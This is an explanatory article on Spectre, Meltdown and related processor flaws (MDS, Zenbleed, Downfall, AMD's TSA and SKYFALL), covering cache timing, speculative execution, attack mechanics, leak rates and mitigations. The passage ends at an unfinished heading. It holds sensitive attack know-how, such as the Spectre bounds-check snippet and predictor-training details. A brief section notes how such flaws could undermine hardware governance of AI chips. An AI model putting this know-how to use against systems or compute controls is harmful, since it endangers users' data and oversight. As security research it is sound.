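# Spectre, Meltdown and design-level flaws shared across whole processor families

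## How processors run ahead of their programs

Meltdown and Spectre are two groups of security flaws in computer processors that researchers disclosed in January 2018. Each lets a program learn data that the machine should keep from it, such as passwords or the memory of another program, and neither depends on a mistake in the software. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, traced Meltdown to Intel hardware designs going back to at least 2010. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, demonstrated Spectre on Intel and AMD processors and on phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm. Both flaws arise because nearly all fast processors save time by carrying out instructions before establishing that the program needs them, then throwing away the results if it does not. The discarded work leaves traces inside the processor, which a program can detect by timing its own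 reads of memory.

### Architecture and microarchitecture

A program reaches the processor as a long list of instructions, each a small step such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory or jumping to another place in the list. The architecture is the published contract between software and processor. It lists the instructions and defines what each must do to memory and to the registers, the small set of storage slots that instructions work on directly. The microarchitecture is the internal machinery, such as caches, predictors and buffers, that a particular design uses to carry out those instructions. Intel and AMD both make x86 processors, but the machinery inside them is quite different. Similarly, Nvidia's recent data-centre processor Vera and its predecessor Grace both run Arm programs, although Nvidia designed Vera's cores itself and used Arm's designs for Grace. Moore, Green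 and McIntosh-Smith (2026), in *NVIDIA Vera*, measured Vera at an average of 1.89 times Grace's performance over a range of scientific workloads.

An architecture permits such differences because it specifies the results a program must produce but almost nothing about their timing. *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019) traces this convention to IBM's System/360 of 1964. Its great advantage is that old software keeps working on new and faster machines.

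*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) defines the distinction between architecture and microarchitecture mathematically. Let A be the set of architectural states, meaning all possible contents of the registers and memory. An architecture is a function from A to A that maps the present state to the state after one more instruction. A microarchitecture also has caches and predictors, whose possible contents form a set M, so it is a function from A × M to A × M that advances the state by one clock cycle instead of one instruction. The number of cycles an instruction takes may depend on the contents of the caches and predictors as well as the values in registers and memory.

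Reineke's toy example is a processor whose division unit takes 32 cycles, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. Every result complies with the architecture, but anyone who can time a division learns something about the divisor. The same program would not leak this information on a processor where every division takes the same time. A programmer who knows only the architecture cannot tell whether a processor has this leak, and makers do not publish their microarchitectures in enough detail to determine it.

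### Caches

The timing differences that matter most here come from memory. Main memory is slow compared with the processor, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in smaller, faster caches. A cache stores data in blocks called lines, typically 64 or 128 bytes long. When a program reads an address, the processor looks for its line in the first-level cache (L1), then in L2, and on many chips then in an L3 shared by several cores, the chip's separate processing units. If it finds the line in any of these caches, the read is a hit. If every level misses, the processor fetches the line from main memory and keeps a copy in the cache in case the program reads it again.

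The table shows how many clock cycles one read takes on three recent chips. The Intel and AMD figures come from *Analyzing Lion Cove’s Memory Subsystem in Arrow Lake*, by the hardware-testing site Chips and Cheese, and the Apple figures come from *Residual GPU Cache State on Apple M4 Pro* (2026).

| Chip | L1 | L2 | L3 | Main memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core Ultra 9 285K | 4 | 17 | about 84 | over 565 |
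| AMD Ryzen 9 9900X | 4 | 14 | about 48 | over 484 |
| Apple M4 Pro | about 4 | about 28 | – | about 510 |

The middle columns vary a good deal between designs. A read from the very large L3 on Intel's Xeon 6 server chips takes around 130 cycles, according to Chips and Cheese's *A Look into Intel Xeon 6’s Memory Subsystem*. The outer columns hardly vary, and on every chip in the table a read from main memory takes more than a hundred times as long as a read from L1.

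At its top speed of 5.7 billion cycles a second, the Intel chip goes through 565 cycles in about 100 nanoseconds. Each core can handle up to eight instructions per cycle, so a core that waited for one value from memory would miss the chance to carry out more than 4,000 instructions.

### Out-of-order execution, retirement and prediction

Designers therefore let the core keep working during a delayed memory read. Under out-of-order execution, the core starts each instruction as soon as its inputs are ready, even if that departs from program order. An addition that doesn't depend on the missing value can run before the read finishes.

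*This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) traces the idea to the IBM 360/91 of the late 1960s, which made each result final as soon as the instruction finished. As a result, exceptions arrived out of order. An exception occurs when an instruction cannot complete, such as a division by zero or a read from a forbidden address, and control passes to the operating system. Later designs added a stage called retirement. Instructions may still finish in any order, but they wait in a reorder buffer, and the core makes their results final in program order. If an instruction has caused an exception, the core acts on it only when that instruction's turn to retire comes. By then the core may already have worked on later instructions, and it discards their results.

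The size of the reorder buffer limits how far ahead a core can run. Hill and colleagues put its capacity at 224 instructions in Intel's Skylake design. In *Next Generation “Zen 5” Core*, Cohen, Subramony and Clark (2024) of AMD put it at 448 in their company's design, or 224 for each of two programs sharing the core.

A stretch of several hundred instructions usually contains many branches, points where the program's next step depends on some value. If that value is still on its way from memory, the core cannot yet determine which instructions come next, so its branch predictor predicts them from a record of how earlier branches turned out. In the simplest predictors, this record is a counter of one or two bits per branch. That works well for a loop that repeats a hundred times before it stops, because predicting another repeat is wrong only once. Modern predictors also use the pattern of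 recent outcomes. For branches that can lead to many different places, a table called the branch target buffer stores where each one went before. Both Zen 5 and Vera can predict two taken branches per cycle.

In speculative execution, the core makes a guess, saves a checkpoint of its registers and continues along the predicted path. If the guess proves right when the value arrives, the core keeps the work and has saved hundreds of cycles. If the guess proves wrong, the core restores the registers and resumes on the correct path, having lost little compared with waiting. Transient execution is the broader term for any execution whose results the processor later discards, whether because of a wrong guess or because an earlier instruction caused an exception. Hill and colleagues conjecture that a processor without speculation could hardly be a viable high-performance product, which is why no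 maker responded to Spectre and Meltdown in 2018 by simply switching speculation off.

### User programs and the kernel

A computer runs many programs at once, and they must not read one another's memory. The kernel, the central part of the operating system, enforces this with the processor's help. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations using page tables. The kernel sets up separate tables for each program, and a program cannot address a location that its tables leave out. The tables also hold permissions, including one that reserves a page of memory for the kernel, which runs in a privileged mode of the processor. If an ordinary program tries to read such a page, the processor raises an exception.

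Before 2018, every program's page tables included the kernel's pages. Lipp and colleagues explain that this made the frequent switches between program and kernel fast, because the tables didn't have to change. On Linux and Apple's OS X, the kernel's portion covered all of physical memory. An ordinary program on these systems therefore had valid addresses for nearly everything in memory, and only the permission check, which Meltdown bypasses, prevented it from reading the contents.

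### What the time of one read reveals

Page tables protect the contents of memory, but programs can still share caches, and one program's activity changes how fast another's reads are. A side channel leaks information through a side effect such as timing, rather than through the intended output. Side channels are much older than microprocessors. Randal recounts how, in 1956, British intelligence used a bugged telephone to listen to a cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in London and worked out its settings from the clicks.

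Both the Meltdown and the Spectre researchers used a cache technique called Flush+Reload, which Yarom and Falkner introduced in their 2014 paper *FLUSH+RELOAD*. When two programs use the same library of code, the operating system commonly keeps a single copy in memory and lets both read it. The spying program removes one line of that shared copy from all the caches, waits a moment, then reads the line and times the read. If the read is fast, the other program used the line in the meantime and so brought it back into the cache; if the read is slow, it did not.

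Reads from the L1 cache and reads from main memory are easy to tell apart by timing. Yarom and Falkner timed 100,000 of each on an Intel desktop processor. Virtually all the L1 reads took 44 cycles, including measurement overhead. Over 98% of the main memory reads took between 270 and 290 cycles, and none took less than 200.

The lines a program touches in a shared library can reveal the program's secrets, even though the library itself is public. Yarom and Falkner demonstrated this with GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. The version they attacked processed its secret key one bit at a time and ran its multiplication code only when the bit was 1. By watching when that code entered the cache, they recovered on average 96.7% of the key's bits from a single signature or decryption, even with the spy and the victim in separate virtual machines.

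Cryptographic programmers already used constant-time programming to prevent this sort of leak. They write code so that secrets never affect which instructions run, which addresses the code reads, or the inputs of any instruction whose duration varies. *Granite* (2026) lists several major libraries that follow this rule. The defence is sound as long as the processor executes only what the program specifies.

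### Why rollback leaves the cache alone

During transient execution, the processor may perform reads that a correct execution of the program would never perform, and each of those reads can bring a line into the cache. Rollback then restores the registers but leaves the line in the cache.

Lipp and colleagues isolated the effect in a small experiment that involved no secret. Their program deliberately caused an exception. The code after it, which should never have run, read from one of 256 pages of memory, selected by the number 84. The read never retired, but when they later timed a read from each page, only page 84 was fast. Because the address of the discarded read depended on the number, ordinary code could recover that number from the timings.

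Designers saw no reason to clean up the cache. A cache holds copies, so an extra copy cannot change any result the program computes. Undoing the change would mean tracking every line that the new data displaced and fetching it back, only to remove data the program may well need soon. The definition of a correct processor did not require cleanup either. In Reineke's terms, a microarchitecture implements its architecture correctly if the sequence of states in A, observed as instructions retire, matches the sequence the architecture prescribes. This condition does not restrict what remains in M, so a processor can satisfy it completely and still leak information.

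Kocher and colleagues note that people had assumed wrong speculation had no consequences for security because processors undid it. Randal is somewhat more critical of the profession. Designers worked out speculation decades before anyone thought of microarchitectural side channels, which excuses the pioneers. But by the mid-2000s the security researcher Colin Percival had examined the risk of combining speculation with shared caches. Yarom and Falkner later warned that speculative execution could bring lines into the cache that the victim had never really used. They treated these as false positives for the attacker to filter out, but four years later Spectre used them to leak data.

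### Microcode, enclaves, attestation and roots of trust

Makers can change some of a processor's behaviour after selling it by updating its microcode, the low-level code inside the chip that controls how the processor carries out certain operations. An update can alter those operations or add new controls for the operating system to use, but it cannot change the circuits.

The kernel can normally read the memory of every program, which is a security risk for anyone running software on a machine that someone else administers. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area meant to keep data secret even from the operating system. Intel's SGX is a well-known example.

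The owner of those secrets needs some assurance that a remote machine has such an enclave before sending them to it. In attestation, the chip provides this assurance by signing a statement about what it is and what code it is running. It signs with a secret attestation key, so anyone who obtains that key can sign false statements that look genuine.

A root of trust is the component whose correctness all other security checks on a device depend on. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it in its glossary entry *roots of trust* as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". If the root is faulty, those checks may pass when they should fail.

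### Governance logic

Governance logic means circuits or firmware that measure, report or restrict how people use a chip. Current proposals concern the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The think tank CNAS (2024) sketched a hardened security module for all high-performance data-centre AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, which could, for example, verify a chip's approximate location or limit the computation used to train a model. Designers of such schemes should worry about flaws common to a whole processor family, because the schemes put the same mechanism in every chip they cover, and one weakness could undermine the reports or restrictions of all those chips together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that makers can fix some firmware flaws after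 manufacture but typically not hardware flaws. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses that the party under restriction has physical possession of the device, which puts this likely attacker in a strong position. How far the flaws of 2018 carry over depends on whether the governance logic shares caches, predictors and cores with the software it monitors or restricts.

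## Meltdown and other leaks of forbidden data

In the experiment with page 84, the program already knew the number it recovered. Meltdown instead recovers a number from kernel memory, which the program isn't allowed to read. The attacker only needs to be able to run an ordinary program on the machine. Lipp and colleagues assumed an operating system with no bugs and with its usual defences active.

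### From a forbidden read to a fast page

Suppose one byte of a password, a number from 0 to 255, is stored in kernel memory and has the value 84. A program instructs the processor to load that byte into a register. The program's page tables include the kernel's pages, so the processor can translate the address and fetch the byte. In parallel, it checks the page's permissions, and the check fails. A vulnerable chip records an exception but doesn't act on it until the load retires. In the meantime, it passes the byte to any instructions waiting for it.

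The attacker has put two such instructions directly after the load. The first multiplies the byte by 4,096, the number of bytes in a page. The second reads from that offset in a 256-page array belonging to the attacker's program. If the secret byte is 84, the address is 344,064 bytes into the array, at the start of page 84. The program is allowed to read the array, but the address depends on a byte that the program is not allowed to see. The processor brings the line at that address into the cache.

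When the forbidden load is due to retire, the core raises the exception and discards the later work, but the cached line stays. As in the earlier experiment, the program times a read from each page. Page 84 is the fast one, which reveals the byte, and the program can then move on to the next address. Processors often fetch neighbouring lines in advance, which would blur the result, so the program spaces its reads at least a page apart. The hardware that fetches those lines cannot cross from one page into the next.

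Meltdown works only if the dependent read starts before the exception takes effect. Sometimes the read starts too late, and the core has already replaced the forbidden value in the register with zero, so the attacker sees a zero that may not be the real value. Lipp and colleagues therefore describe Meltdown as a kind of race between fetching data from an address and checking the permission for that address.

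### What the 2018 tests measured

An exception normally ends the program that caused it, which would end the attack after one byte. The researchers had two ways to avoid this. Operating systems let a program handle certain exceptions with its own routine and then continue. Some Intel chips also had a feature called TSX, which groups memory operations so that the processor either completes them all or undoes them all. If one fails, the processor undoes the group without reporting the exception.

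The team compared the two methods on a Core i7-6700K, a desktop chip of Intel's Skylake generation, by leaking 12 MB of kernel data whose contents they already knew. When they suppressed exceptions with TSX, they read 503 KB per second and got 0.02% of the bytes wrong. When they handled the exceptions instead, they read 123 KB per second with an error rate of 0.03%. At these speeds, copying 8 GB of memory would take between four and five hours with TSX and more than 18 hours without it. Both speeds come from a version of the attack that recovered one bit at a time, because a single bit needs only one timing, while recovering a whole byte at once meant timing 256 pages, which took far longer than the forbidden read itself.

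Researchers got Meltdown to work on seven Intel laptop and desktop chips in the laboratory, from a two-core Celeron G540 to the i7-6700K. It also worked on two Xeon server chips, the E5-2676 v3 and the E5-2650 v4, in virtual machines rented from Amazon and DigitalOcean. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and one physical server can run many of them. The researchers did not try to read other customers' memory on those servers. On their own i7-6700K, they recovered passwords from Firefox's password manager.

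The choice of operating system made little difference. The attack succeeded on Linux kernels from version 2.6.32 to 4.13.0 and on an up-to-date Windows 10. Linux could place kernel memory at a random location, but on a machine with 8 GB of memory an attacker needed at most 128 trial reads to find it. Customers of cheap hosting companies were perhaps the most exposed. These companies often separate customers only by containers, which are isolated groups of programs that share one kernel. From inside one container, the researchers could read the memory of all the others on the machine.

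The team could not leak any kernel memory on AMD and Arm processors, but this did not prove those chips safe. The experiment without a secret worked reliably on both, so they too went on executing instructions after an illegal access. Lipp and colleagues suggested that their code might have been too slow to win the race on those chips, and that a better version might succeed.

Operating systems soon removed nearly all of the kernel's pages from programs' page tables, a change called kernel page-table isolation. The forbidden address then maps to no physical memory, so the processor has nothing to fetch. This stops Meltdown, but not attacks that don't need the secret's address.

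### Leaks from internal buffers

Three attacks of that sort, RIDL, ZombieLoad and Fallout, became public in May 2019. All three affect Intel processors and take data from small buffers between the core and its caches. Fallout reads the store buffer, which holds values that a program has written until they can enter the L1 cache. ZombieLoad and RIDL read the line fill buffers, which hold lines on their way into L1 from the outer caches or main memory. RIDL can also take data from the load ports, the circuits through which values reach the core.

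Programs that take turns on a core use the same buffers, and the core does not erase entries after use. To exploit this, an attacker issues a load that cannot complete normally, because it either causes an exception or needs an assist, a short microcode routine that the processor runs in unusual cases. Until the core handles the exception or assist, it lets later instructions continue with whatever value the buffer supplies, which may be left over from the kernel or another program. The core eventually discards the work, but as in Meltdown, a dependent read has already left a trace in the cache.

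Meltdown lets an attacker choose an address and read its contents, while an attack on the buffers captures only data that recently passed through them. The attacker has to repeat it many times and pick out the useful pieces, which is reflected in Intel's name for the group, microarchitectural data sampling (MDS). Researchers reported the store-buffer leak, Fallout, to Intel in January 2019, and Intel replied that it already knew of the problem. Fallout was particularly embarrassing because it worked on new Intel chips with a hardware fix for Meltdown.

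Researchers at Google disclosed two further leaks in the summer of 2023, both involving vector registers. These wide registers hold several numbers at once, and programs use them for encryption and for copying text, so passwords and keys regularly pass through them. Daniel Moghimi's Downfall affects Intel designs from Skylake in 2015 to Tiger Lake in 2020. It exploits the gather instruction, which collects values from scattered places in memory into one vector register. The processor speeds this up with an internal buffer, and during transient execution a gather could pass on old data that another program had left in the buffer.

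Zenbleed, discovered by Tavis Ormandy, affects AMD's Zen 2 design. When a Zen 2 core clears the upper half of a vector register, it sets a flag that means "zero" instead of writing zeros, and frees the storage behind the register for other uses. If the core did this on a wrong guess, the rollback removed the flag, but by then the storage could contain another program's data. The attacker could read that data directly from the register, without cache timing. In Reineke's terms, Zenbleed is a plain error because the sequence of architectural states is wrong. A processor with Meltdown or MDS leaks data even though every architectural state it produces is correct.

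Researchers are still finding new leaks of this kind in old designs. In April 2026, *Xen Security Advisory 488* (2026) credited researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, with finding that data remains in the floating-point divider, the circuit that divides numbers with fractional parts. AMD lists its oldest Zen designs, Zen and Zen+, as affected. It rates the flaw's severity at only 2.0 out of 10 because the divider exposes a narrow range of data and privileged code such as the kernel seldom does floating-point arithmetic.

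### AMD's Transient Scheduler Attacks

During the first wave of attacks, AMD's processors seemed vulnerable to comparatively few leaks of forbidden data. In July 2025, AMD disclosed a new group called Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA). A core's scheduler controls when each waiting instruction starts. Because a read that hits the L1 cache normally finishes within a few cycles, the scheduler can start the instructions that depend on the value before confirming that the right value has arrived.

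Sometimes a load appears to complete when it has not, which AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) calls a false completion. Instructions that depend on the load briefly use invalid data. The core then detects the error and repeats the load and those instructions, so the program's results are correct. But the invalid data may belong to someone else, and AMD identified two places it can come from.

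In the variant called TSA-L1, the data comes from the L1 cache. A line's address determines which small group of cache slots can hold it, but not which slot in the group. Checking every slot would take time and power, so an AMD core predicts the slot from a microtag, a short code that it calculates from the virtual address. Different addresses can have the same microtag, so a load can match a slot that contains another program's line. The core then passes on data from that slot before the full address comparison detects the mistake.

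The other variant, TSA-SQ, involves the store queue, which holds writes in progress. If a program writes a value and immediately reads it back, the core can take the value directly from the queue. Occasionally the read finds a write to the right address whose value is not ready yet. The read may then receive the value that an older write left in the same place in the queue.

AMD's design already blocked the last step of a Meltdown-style attack. Loads and stores that receive invalid data from a false completion do not fetch anything or change the cache, so the attacker cannot find a page that loads faster than the others. But the invalid data can still change how long other instructions take, much as the divisor does in Reineke's toy processor, and the attacker can measure the difference.

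According to AMD's analysis, TSA-L1 could leak data from the kernel to a program, between programs, between virtual machines, or to a virtual machine from the hypervisor, the software that runs all the virtual machines on a server. AMD considers only leaks from kernel to program likely for TSA-SQ, because the queue is small and the other transitions involve enough writes to overwrite it.

AMD published no leak rate, but it explained that an attacker has to make the victim run many times to steal data reliably, because the conditions for a false completion disappear as soon as the core detects one. This is easiest against the kernel, which any program can call repeatedly. AMD does not believe that a malicious website could carry out the attack.

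The vulnerable processors were AMD's Zen 3 and Zen 4 generations. The Hacker News' *AMD Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) lists more than twenty product lines, including Ryzen desktop and laptop chips and third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors. It also lists the Instinct MI300A, a data-centre accelerator that combines Zen 4 cores with a graphics processor.

Researchers at Microsoft and ETH Zurich made the discovery through automated testing. In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) generated random programs that cross a security boundary, such as the one between the kernel and a user program. They ran each program with different data on the protected side and measured the traces it left in the hardware. They used a simple model of the processor to predict what an attacker could learn through permitted leaks. The tool reported a leak beyond those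 permitted when two sets of data left different traces even though the model predicted they would look the same to the attacker.

The team ran the tool for 88 machine-days on three Intel and three AMD processors, with only two false alarms. It found four new leaks and every known type that their set-up could reveal, including Meltdown, MDS and Foreshadow, a relative of Meltdown from 2018. AMD issued an identifier for each of the four new leaks. The two more serious ones, TSA-L1 and TSA-SQ, each have a severity of 5.6 out of 10. The other two, rated 3.8, resemble Meltdown on a very small scale, because they let a program infer the contents of certain control registers that the system forbids it to read. Oleksenko and colleagues reported all this to the manufacturers in June 2024, a year before it became public.

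### The correction for Zen 5

AMD's guidance of July 2025 listed only the processor family that contains Zen 3 and Zen 4 as vulnerable, and said that most models of the next family, which contains Zen 5, were not. AMD withdrew that assurance in autumn 2026. It now describes Zen 5 processors as "impacted differently from previously characterized AMD processors", according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). The Xen Project, which maintains a widely used hypervisor, told its users that AMD had previously declared Zen 5 free of TSA-SQ and TSA-L1 and had since corrected that statement.

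The correction came with a third variant, CVE-2026-0004, which Xen calls TSA-Fill. It may let an attacker who can run code on the machine infer data in the L1 cache. Google, which rents out virtual machines on Zen 5 servers, rated the three flaws together as medium severity. Neither company reported any attack that used them.

The original disclosure was on July 8, 2025, but microcode against the flaws on Zen 5 didn't reach linux-firmware, the collection of updates that Linux systems draw on, until September 23, 2026. For more than fourteen months, the manufacturer's stated position was that Zen 5 machines didn't need a mitigation. The error also affected software, because an operating system decides whether to switch on a mitigation partly from what the processor reports about itself. Google had to change the information that its virtual machines report before updated kernels in them could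 turn on their protections.

Haste probably doesn't explain this, because AMD had known about the original flaws since June 2024, employed the circuits' designers, and had a year to examine its newest design before publishing.

### Why new hardware can close these leaks

In nearly all these attacks, the core passes on a value before it has confirmed that the load is allowed to return it. *Speculation at Fault*, by Hofmann, Vannacci and colleagues, identifies processor exceptions as the source of Meltdown, MDS and Foreshadow. In Meltdown, a permission bit forbids the load. In many of the buffer leaks and in TSA, the program may be allowed to read the address it requests, but the core supplies a value from somewhere else. The processor eventually detects the error and repairs the program's results, but too late to keep the value from the instructions that follow.

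A correct program never needs a value that the processor is about to discard, so designers can withhold it and still keep the benefits of executing instructions ahead of time. Spectre is harder to remove because the victim program is allowed to read the data, so no permission check would fail.

Finishing the permission check before starting the fetch would stop Meltdown, but it would delay every read from memory. Lipp and colleagues preferred to reserve the upper half of all addresses for the kernel and the lower half for programs, so that the processor could tell from the address alone whether a read was forbidden. They expected this to have very little effect on speed, though they did not build such a processor. A chip can also let the fetch go ahead and substitute a harmless value, such as zero, until the check is complete.

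Repairs of this kind are practical. Oleksenko and colleagues note that Intel and AMD have changed their hardware to address Meltdown, Foreshadow and MDS. But each structure that can supply a value needs its own repair, and the number of such structures has kept growing.

| Leak | Disclosed | Where the data comes from | Affected designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | 2018 | Memory on kernel-only pages | Intel, from at least 2010 |
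| Fallout | 2019 | Store buffer | Intel, 2010s |
| RIDL, ZombieLoad | 2019 | Line fill buffers (RIDL also load ports) | Intel, 2010s |
| Zenbleed | 2023 | Storage behind vector registers | AMD Zen 2 |
| Downfall | 2023 | Buffer used by the gather instruction | Intel, Skylake to Tiger Lake |
| TSA-L1 | 2025 | L1 cache, through the microtag | AMD Zen 3 and Zen 4; Zen 5 added in 2026 |
| TSA-SQ | 2025 | Store queue | AMD Zen 3 and Zen 4; Zen 5 added in 2026 |
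| Divider leak | 2026 | Floating-point divider | AMD Zen and Zen+ |
| TSA-Fill | 2026 | L1 cache | AMD Zen 5 |

*SKYFALL*, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google made public in November 2026, also exploits the microtags used in TSA-L1. Earlier attacks had used microtags that the core calculates from virtual addresses. The team discovered that AMD's processors also calculate them from physical addresses and from addresses internal to the chip. An attacker who already controls privileged software can choose a virtual address whose microtag collides with one of these, and sample data that no program can address, including decrypted microcode. AMD's protections against TSA had gaps on these paths. In one case, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), a virtual machine that fails to start leaves part of its saved state in the cache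 because the processor skips the usual cleanup. AMD's list of fixes includes new microcode for this, dated August 12, 2026.

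## Spectre: misleading the processor's predictions

In Meltdown, the attacker's own program reads the forbidden data. A Spectre attacker instead gets other software, the victim, to read its own data during transient execution and leave a trace of it in the cache. The victim may be the kernel, another program, or a browser that runs a web page's code. The victim doesn't need a bug. The attacker only has to influence what the processor predicts while the victim runs.

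### Variant 1: running past a bounds check

Kocher and colleagues explain the first variant with two lines of code:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 4096];
```

An array is a numbered row of values in memory. The victim receives the number x from an untrusted source, for example in a request from an ordinary program to the kernel. The first line is a bounds check, which makes sure array1 has an entry numbered x. If it does, the second line fetches that entry, multiplies it by 4,096 and uses the result as a position in array2.

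Suppose array1 starts at address 1,000 and has 16 entries of one byte each. A secret byte with the value 84 is at address 5,000 in the victim's memory. Entry number x is at address 1,000 + x, so with x = 4,000 the program would read the secret. But 4,000 is not less than 16, so a correct execution never makes that read.

The attacker first sends several harmless values of x, such as 3 or 7. The check passes each time, and the branch predictor records that this branch normally continues to the second line. Then the attacker sends 4,000. The core needs array1_size to evaluate the check, and if the value isn't in the cache, it takes hundreds of cycles to arrive. Meanwhile, the core predicts that the check will pass again and runs the second line with x = 4,000. It reads 84 from address 5,000, multiplies it by 4,096 and starts a read 344,064 bytes into array2, which loads a cache line.

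When array1_size arrives, the core detects the wrong guess and rolls back, but the line from array2 stays in the cache. If the attacker can read array2, perhaps because it is in a shared library, timing a read from each of its 256 pages reveals the 84, as in Meltdown. Otherwise, the attacker can call the victim again with a permitted x and time the whole call. The call tends to be faster if array1[x] is also 84, because the line it needs from array2 is already in the cache.

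Using unoptimised code, Kocher and colleagues read about 10 KB per second in this way on a Core i7-4650U, a laptop chip of Intel's Haswell generation. Fewer than 0.01% of the bytes were wrong. To test how far the core would run ahead, they inserted extra instructions between the check and the reads. The attack still worked with 188 simple instructions in between, just under the 192 that the chip's reorder buffer can hold. The check and the leaking read can therefore be far apart in a program.

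A gadget is a short piece of existing code that leaks data when the processor executes it transiently. Suitable gadgets for variant 1 were not easy to find at first. Horn (2018), who announced the flaws for Google's Project Zero security team, had not identified an exploitable one in existing software. He supplied his own through eBPF, a Linux feature that let ordinary users give the kernel small programs to check for safety and then run. His programs passed the safety check, but during transient execution they read kernel memory at about 2,000 bytes per second.

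### Variant 2: sending the victim to a gadget

An indirect branch can lead almost anywhere, because the program computes the destination as it runs, whereas the branch in a bounds check has only two possible outcomes. Programs use indirect branches when, for example, one line of code handles several types of object, each with its own routine. The core predicts the destination from the branch target buffer. In variant 2, the attacker trains this predictor with the address of a gadget. When the victim reaches its own indirect branch, the core jumps to the gadget and runs it transiently with the victim's permissions.

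A gadget can be as short as two instructions. The first reads a value from memory and adds it to another number, and the second reads from the resulting address. The attacker needs some control over the numbers involved, which is common because registers often still hold outside input when a program calls a function. The gadget must be in memory that the victim can execute, but most programs load several megabytes of shared libraries that the attacker can search. Kocher and colleagues found a gadget in ntdll.dll, a Windows system library. The attacker can even make the core jump into the middle of an x86 instruction, where the remaining bytes may form unintended instructions.

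The attacker can train the predictor from a separate program. Programs that run on the same core share a predictor, and on the chips tested in 2018 its entries did not record which program had created them or contain complete addresses. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google engineers, explains that designers shortened the addresses to save space. An occasional mix-up between two branches would cause a wrong guess, which the core could correct with little delay.

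Horn worked out the details by experiment on a Haswell server chip. Its general predictor uses only the lowest 31 bits of a branch's address, so it cannot distinguish two branches whose addresses differ only in the higher bits. Suppose a branch at the hexadecimal address 4141 0004 1000 has led to 4141 0004 5123. The core will then predict that a branch at 4242 0004 1000 leads to 4242 0004 5123, even if that branch has never run. This is particularly useful against the kernel, because an ordinary program can't put code at the kernel's addresses but can put a branch at an address with the same lowest 31 bits as a kernel branch.

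At first, fewer than 1% of Horn's attempts to redirect the kernel succeeded. Haswell has a second predictor for indirect calls, which combines the low 12 bits of the branch's address with a compressed history of the last 29 branches taken. In a test where two programs first ran the same series of branches, one could redirect the other over 99% of the time. According to Kocher and colleagues, Haswell's history uses only the low 20 bits of each earlier destination, while AMD's Ryzen uses the low 12 bits of only about nine earlier branches.

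Kocher and colleagues also tested a victim that repeated a pattern of 32 indirect jumps. Their attacking program copied the first 31 and then jumped to the gadget's address, which redirected the victim's last jump 99.7% of the time on the Haswell laptop chip and 98.6% on a newer Kaby Lake chip. The attack stopped working when the attacker ran on a different core, because each core has its own predictor.

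Reading useful data was slower, as the table of their results shows.

| What the attack read | Variant | Intel chip | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a test program | 1 | Core i7-4650U | about 10,000 |
| Linux kernel memory, using eBPF | 1 | Xeon E5-1650 v3 | about 2,000 to 5,000 |
| Memory of a Windows program | 2 | Core i7-4650U | 41 |
| Hypervisor memory, from a virtual machine | 2 | Xeon E5-1650 v3 | 1,809 |

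The last attack is the most worrying for cloud companies, whose customers normally control the operating system in their own virtual machines. It used the hypervisor's copy of the eBPF interpreter as a gadget, although a virtual machine has no legitimate way to call that code. However, Horn's version targeted a single kernel release and needed 10 to 30 minutes of preparation on a machine with 64 GB of memory.

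The rates all come from Intel chips, but both variants also worked on AMD's Ryzen and on Arm-based processors.

### Return addresses and delayed writes

When a function finishes, the program returns to the place that called it. Many parts of a program may call the same function, so the place it last returned to is a poor predictor of the next one. The core therefore stores the return address of each recent call in a return stack buffer, which typically has 16 entries, and uses the newest entry as its prediction. The program also keeps a copy of the address in memory, which determines where it actually returns. If that copy isn't in the cache, the core may follow the prediction for several hundred cycles.

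Koruyeh, Khasawneh and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Returns! Speculation Attacks using the Return Stack Buffer*, describe four ways in which the two copies can come to differ:

- A program makes more nested calls than the buffer can hold.
- A program changes the return address in memory, which leaves the buffer's entry as it was.
- A call runs transiently, and its entry survives the rollback.
- The core switches to another program, whose first returns then use entries from the previous one.

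In the last case, an attacker can control the guess by running on the core just before the victim.

Koruyeh and colleagues demonstrated their attacks only on Intel processors, although AMD and Arm designs have return buffers too. On Arm chips, *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) found that a program could mislead the predictions of its own returns, but found no leakage between programs. Maisuradze and Rossow concluded in *ret2spec* (2018) that the Spectre defences already in operating systems could cover attacks between programs. Koruyeh and colleagues objected that the relevant defence, which refills the buffer with harmless addresses on entry to the kernel, was missing on Intel's Xeon servers and older Core i7 chips. They conceded that their simplest attack was unlikely to be practical.

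Variant 4 exploits a processor's guess that a read does not depend on an earlier write. Suppose a program overwrites a password with zeros and then reads the same location. Until the core has computed the address of the write, it cannot tell whether the read depends on it, so a predictor guesses from past behaviour whether the read can safely go first. If it wrongly lets the read go first, the read returns the old password, and later instructions can leak it before the core detects the conflict and repeats the read. Ken Johnson of Microsoft and Jann Horn discovered this independently, according to Microsoft's *Analysis and mitigation of speculative store bypass (CVE-2018-3639)* (2018). Intel (2018) rated its severity at 4.3 out of 10.

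Some processors also make the opposite guess, that a read will match an earlier write, and give the read the written value before checking the addresses. If the addresses differ, the read has received data from an unrelated location. An attacker can influence either guess only by running or repeatedly calling the affected code. Mcilroy and colleagues found variant 4 difficult to exploit reliably because they could not observe the predictor's internal state.

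### Why no permission check fails

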